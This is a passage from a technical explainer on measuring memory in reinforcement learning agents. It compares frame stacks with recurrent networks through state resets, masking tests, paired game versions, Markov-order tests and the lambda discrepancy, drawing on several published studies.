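A researcher can vary the lag without artificial frames by delaying the moment of choice, then measure D at each lag. With a four-frame window, the reaction should stop abruptly after lag 3, whereas with recurrent memory it may only weaken. If the event stays on the screen for several frames, the researcher has to count the lag from the last of them, or the window will seem longer than it is.

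A recurrent agent can also stop reacting after a few steps, for instance because it trained only on short delays, so a cutoff at lag 4 does not prove that the window is the cause. Retraining with eight frames can test this, because a cutoff caused by the window should move to lag 8. If it stays at lag 4, either the agent has not learned to use the additional frames or something else causes the cutoff.

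The position of the cutoff is a better measure here than the score, because a longer stack can make learning harder and lower the score even though it contains more of the past. Several training runs are also necessary, because two runs with the same window can end in different policies.

The T-maze experiments in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* show why it helps to test lags longer than those in training. They compare a Decision Transformer, which looks back over a fixed number of steps, with an LSTM. Both learn from recorded play. When trained on corridors of length 300, the transformer turned correctly every time and the LSTM 87% of the time. When trained on corridors of length 600 and 900, the LSTM failed almost completely, while the transformer still did well. On these results alone, the transformer appears to have the better memory.

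In corridors longer than those in training, the ranking reversed. The transformer failed once the sign lay outside its context, whereas an LSTM that had trained successfully on shorter corridors could handle much longer ones. However, the LSTM was hard to train on long sequences, while the transformer used a long window well. Testing at a single corridor length would have revealed only one of these differences.

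### Resetting the recurrent state

To test for learned memory, a researcher can set the recurrent state to zero just before the agent processes its current input. An LSTM that receives one frame at a time then loses everything older than that frame. If the agent also has a frame stack, the reset leaves the last *k* frames in place, because they are in a buffer outside the network. A flash from three steps earlier is still in the stack if *k* is at least 4, so the agent can react to it with an empty recurrent state.

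The timing of the reset matters even if the agent acts much later. Number the steps from the flash and suppose the agent has to choose at step 20. If the reset comes just before step 2, the next two stacks still contain the flash:

| Step | Stack | Can the LSTM store the flash again? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | g, F, g, g | yes |
| 3 | F, g, g, g | yes |
| 4 | g, g, g, g | no |

The LSTM can therefore recover the flash and carry it to step 20. A reset removes the flash permanently only if it comes after the LSTM has processed the stack at step 3. In general, the reset has to come after the network has processed the last stack that contains the event. If the agent must act sooner, the researcher has to reset the state and remove the event from the stack at the same time.

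A zero state can also be unusual in the middle of a game, so a drop in score might occur because the network handles unfamiliar states poorly, not because it lost a particular memory. DRQN trained on sequences that began with a zero state, which reduces this problem. Another test swaps recurrent states between matched histories. Both states then come from real play, and if the state carries the flash, the reaction should reverse.

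*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) included an influential early test that restricted an agent's history without removing it. The paper introduced R2D2, an LSTM agent that quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games. Its main subject was how to train a recurrent network on stored play when the stored recurrent states have become outdated.

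Kapturowski and colleagues tested how far back trained agents relied on their memory by rebuilding the recurrent state before each action from only the last n observations, starting from a zero state. Performance declined gradually as n became smaller, both in Ms. Pacman and in a three-dimensional navigation task that requires memory. It declined faster in agents trained with stored recurrent states than in agents that had started every training sequence from a zero state, which suggests that the zero starts had taught agents to rely less on the distant past.

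The Atari version of R2D2 also received four-frame stacks. Rebuilding its state from n stacks therefore gave it access to n + 3 frames, so it could still estimate velocities even at n = 1. The decline in Ms. Pacman is surprising because four frames are supposed to make the game almost fully observable. The LSTM may have found useful older information, but the agent may also have come to depend on a familiar recurrent state that added little to what it could infer from the current stack. Restricting the history measures how much the agent relies on it but does not establish that the history was necessary.

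### Masking a visible trace

Masking the scorch mark tests whether the agent is reacting to it. If the agent receives only one frame and has no recurrent state, masking the mark in that frame should end the reaction.

In a four-frame stack, however, the agent can still react to the mark in the older frames if the researcher masks it only in the current one. That would be window memory of the mark, not of the flash. To remove the mark's influence completely, the researcher must mask it in all four frames or, with an LSTM, from the moment it first appears.

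Painting over part of the screen can itself disturb the network, especially if it leaves a patch that never occurs in the game. Painting a similar patch over an unimportant part of the screen helps to measure this effect. Another useful test is to replace a left mark with a right one. An agent that follows the mark should then move to the other side, which the disturbance alone would not be expected to cause.

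Masking works only for traces that the researcher suspects. An agent's position, an enemy's changed route or the score display might all reveal a past event. Researchers can search for such traces by training a separate classifier to guess the event from the current frame alone. If it guesses better than chance on new episodes, the frame contains a trace. The agent may not be using that trace, so a masking test is still necessary. Performance at chance is weaker evidence that no trace exists, because the classifier may have missed a subtle clue.

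### Paired games and the influence of old frames

Masking can also be part of a game's design. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents ten games, each with a fully observable version and a partially observable one. In the partially observable version of Breakout, for example, the ball disappears. Both versions have the same underlying rules, image format and controls, so the same network can play either, and a researcher can switch between them during an episode.

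Comparing scores on the twins gives two measures:

observability gap = score on the full version − score on the partial version

memory bias = score with memory − score without memory, both on the full version

The gap indicates how much an agent loses when it has to infer hidden information. The bias measures the side effects of adding a memory, such as extra weights or more difficult training. Together they account for the score on the partial version:

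partial score with memory = full score without memory + memory bias − observability gap

The table applies these definitions to the average scores that Wang and colleagues report for two games at the easy setting. The highest possible score is 1. MinGRU is a simplified GRU.

| Game | Agent | Full version | Partial version | Gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleShip | No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | – |
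| BattleShip | LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| BattleShip | MinGRU | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Breakout | No memory | 0.86 | −0.01 | 0.87 | – |
| Breakout | LRU | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Breakout | MinGRU | 0.75 | −0.27 | 1.02 | −0.11 |

In BattleShip, the LRU almost eliminated the loss in score from missing information. In Breakout, both memories lowered the score slightly when the ball was visible, and MinGRU did worse than an agent with no memory when the ball disappeared. Networks with nearly equal scores can also have different strengths. Across all the games, MinGRU and another recurrent network, GDN, averaged 0.471 and 0.469 on the partial versions. GDN's gap was smaller by 0.090, but its memory bias was more negative by 0.091, so the two differences cancelled out.

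An agent can have a small gap between its scores on the full and partial versions without having good memory. In easy Tetris, the LRU agent could barely play and scored −0.99 on both versions, so its gap was zero. On the hard setting of BattleShip, an LRU agent scored 0.60 on the partial version and 0.47 on the full one. Hiding information cannot improve the best possible policy, so this difference must come from training.

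Wang and colleagues state that a frame stack is enough for the partial versions of Breakout and Skittles, a game with flickering obstacles, because the reward depends on a limited number of recent steps. In the other eight games, the history an agent needs grows with the length of the episode. They did not test a frame-stacked agent, so their experiments do not show whether one would learn to use its window in Breakout and Skittles.

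#### Credit spread over irrelevant history

Another measure in the study, called recall density, estimates how much each past frame influences an agent's current value estimate. It starts from the gradient, which is how much the estimate would change if each pixel changed very slightly. For each frame, the method adds up the sizes of these changes across pixels and actions. If G_t is the total for frame t, that frame's share of the influence is

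share of frame t = G_t / (G_0 + G_1 + … + G_n)

where n is the current step. The method averages these shares over many episodes, after rescaling the episodes to the same length.

In every fully observable game, frames from the first two-thirds of the episode substantially influenced the value estimates, even though the current frame is enough to determine future reward under a policy that acts on that frame. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". It occurred with all seven kinds of memory they tested, although the networks had a direct connection through which the current frame could bypass the memory. They found similar patterns with three learning algorithms.

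The shares alone do not prove that the value estimates are wrong, because a network can draw the same fact from both an old frame and the current one and still estimate the value correctly. The shares always add up to 1, so they do not measure the absolute size of the influence. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing an object.

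Wang and colleagues therefore recorded games, added noise to one frame and ran the network over the recording again. The later frames stayed the same, so the noise could affect later decisions only through memory. In the game of balancing a pole on a cart, the noise could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later.

Shuffling the first few frames of an episode also disturbed later decisions, even though the images were unaltered and the network could process each one normally. This happened with a transformer as well as with recurrent networks, so the problem is not limited to recurrent states.

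These results suggest that swapping or overwriting a frame may change an agent's action because the resulting history is abnormal, even if the agent normally makes no use of that frame. But in a feedforward agent with a four-frame stack, the direct effect ends after four decisions, when the altered frame leaves the stack.

### Is the stack long enough?

The tests so far examine an agent, but one can also test whether the environment is Markov of order *k*, in which case a window of that length is enough.

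#### A statistical test of Markov order

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this condition into a statistical test. They train one model to predict the next observation from the current input and action, and another to work backwards to the preceding observation and action. If the input has the Markov property, the errors of the two models should be unrelated. In simplified form, the test checks whether

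average of (next − forward prediction) × (previous − backward prediction) ≈ 0

If this average is clearly different from zero, the past contains information about the future that the current input lacks. A plain product would detect only simple relationships, so Shi and colleagues apply it to sines and cosines of the data at many random frequencies. They also test pairs of observations that are further apart, then compare the largest result with what chance would produce. In theory, the average is zero under the Markov property as long as at least one of the two models is right.

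One way to choose a window length is to test for the Markov property with one observation, then with two joined together, and so on, including the actions in between. The chosen length is the first for which the test does not reject the property.

One example uses eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hourly observation included blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the amount of insulin. The p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 the procedure chose four. A policy learned with four observations also had the highest estimated value of the ten lengths tried, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one observation. These estimates give only modest support to the choice of four, because they come from six people and did not improve steadily between one observation and four (two observations did better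 than three).

A test can fail to reject the Markov property even when the property does not hold. Shi and colleagues also tried a task in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and each sound indicates the correct door 70% of the time. Older sounds always add some evidence, so no finite window has the Markov property. With 50 to 200 episodes and a threshold of 0.1, the test rejected the property well over half the time in almost all settings, but not always. It rejected the property less often for longer windows, which leave less information outside. A designer with little data could therefore stop lengthening the window too early.

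The test can also lead to a longer stack than an agent needs. If an old frame helps predict how background clouds will move, the test may reject the window even though the clouds don't affect reward. The proof also assumes that the policy that generated the data chose actions from the current input alone. Recordings of a recurrent agent violate this assumption, because its actions can carry information from further back.

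#### Two estimates of the same value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test based on reward. It compares two estimates of an observation's value, made with different settings of λ, the look-ahead parameter from Gözel's experiments. At λ = 1, the estimate is the average of the rewards that actually followed. At λ = 0, it is the next reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. The second estimate assumes that the next observation contains everything that matters for the future.

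The λ-discrepancy measures the difference between the two estimates. If Q₁ and Q₀ are the values they assign to an observation and an action, one version is

λ-discrepancy = √(average of (Q₁ − Q₀)²)

In a T-maze, suppose a blue sign means the goal is up and a red sign means it is down. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns 0, with no discount for delay. An agent that receives only the current frame chooses up with probability 2/3.

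| Sign | Average reward that followed (λ = 1) | Estimate through the next observation (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The second method gives 1/2 for both signs because the junction looks the same after either sign and is worth 1/2 on average. That value passes back through the corridor to the start. The difference of 1/6 shows that the junction frame is missing information relevant to reward.

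The same calculation works for a frame stack. If the window is one frame too short, the input at the junction is the same after either sign, and the discrepancy remains. With one more frame, the two signs produce different inputs at the junction, and both methods give 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red.

If the agent went up exactly half the time, both methods would give 1/2 even without the extra frame, and the test would miss the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy in a given environment, almost all policies do, so a small change to the policy will usually expose it.

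In some environments, however, no policy produces a discrepancy. In one example, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction. Going up is correct if the two colours belong to the same family (red with pink, or blue with cyan). Any single colour is equally likely to precede either answer, so both methods assign every observation a value of zero. Allen and colleagues found that adding one bit of memory with random rules almost always revealed the discrepancy.

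This example shows that a designer choosing the length of a frame stack should not stop at the first window with no discrepancy. A one-frame window gives no discrepancy. With two frames, the agent sees both colours just before the junction but has lost the first one at the junction, so a discrepancy can appear. With three frames, the discrepancy disappears again, this time because the window contains everything the agent needs.

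The two values usually come from trained networks, but the proofs apply only to the values that learning eventually settles on, so a difference between two half-trained networks may just be error. A critic that ignores its older frames can also produce a discrepancy even when the stack is long enough, because it behaves as if those frames were missing. The test is therefore worth repeating on a fully observable version of the task, where any discrepancy must come from learning.

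The discrepancy can serve as a training signal as well as a test. Allen and colleagues added a second value network to a recurrent PPO agent and trained the agent to reduce the difference between the two networks' value estimates. This improved its performance in all four large, partially observable tasks they tried.

### When a benchmark tests long-term memory

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* classifies memory tasks by comparing the agent's context length, K, with the correlation horizon, ξ, which is the lag plus one. A task tests short-term memory if ξ ≤ K and long-term memory if ξ > K. For a frame-stacked agent, K is the window length *k*.

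Many tasks contain several events with different horizons. Such a task tests only long-term memory if its shortest horizon is greater than K, and only short-term memory if its longest is at most K. Otherwise, it tests both. The table applies this rule to two frame stacks, using horizons from *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*.

| Task | Horizons | Four frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
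| RepeatPrevious, easy (repeat an earlier observation) | 5 | long-term | short-term |
| RepeatPrevious, medium | 33 | long-term | long-term |
| Minigrid-Memory (recall a cue after a corridor of varying length, at most 21) | 7 to 22 | long-term | short-term |
| Mystery Path (follow an invisible path) | 8 to 26 | long-term | short-term |
| Autoencode, easy (reproduce a sequence in reverse) | 2 to 104 | mixed | mixed |
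| Memory Maze, 9 × 9 (find objects again) | 28 to 1,000 | long-term | mixed |

If an LSTM beats a four-frame agent on easy RepeatPrevious, the LSTM has remembered something outside the other agent's window. But the window was only one frame too short, so the result isn't evidence that the task needs a recurrent network. A fair comparison would include an agent that stacks at least five frames.

Testing an agent on a mix of horizons can hide a memory failure. In one experiment, a transformer agent with a context of 14 steps played Minigrid-Memory with horizons from 7 to 22 and had a high success rate, similar to that of an agent with a context of 22. The cue was often still within the 14-step context. When every episode had a horizon of 22, the agent with the shorter context failed. Reporting success separately for each horizon would reveal the cutoff.

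The rule depends on knowing when the agent last had access to the relevant information. A visible trace shortens the true horizon, possibly to a single frame, and a relay can carry a cue past the end of the window. With either one, a feedforward agent with four frames might succeed at a task that counts as long-term under the rule. Running such an agent as a baseline therefore helps check the benchmark. If it succeeds when its stack should no longer contain the cue, the researcher can look for a trace by masking parts of the screen, and for a relay by forcing the same actions after different cues.
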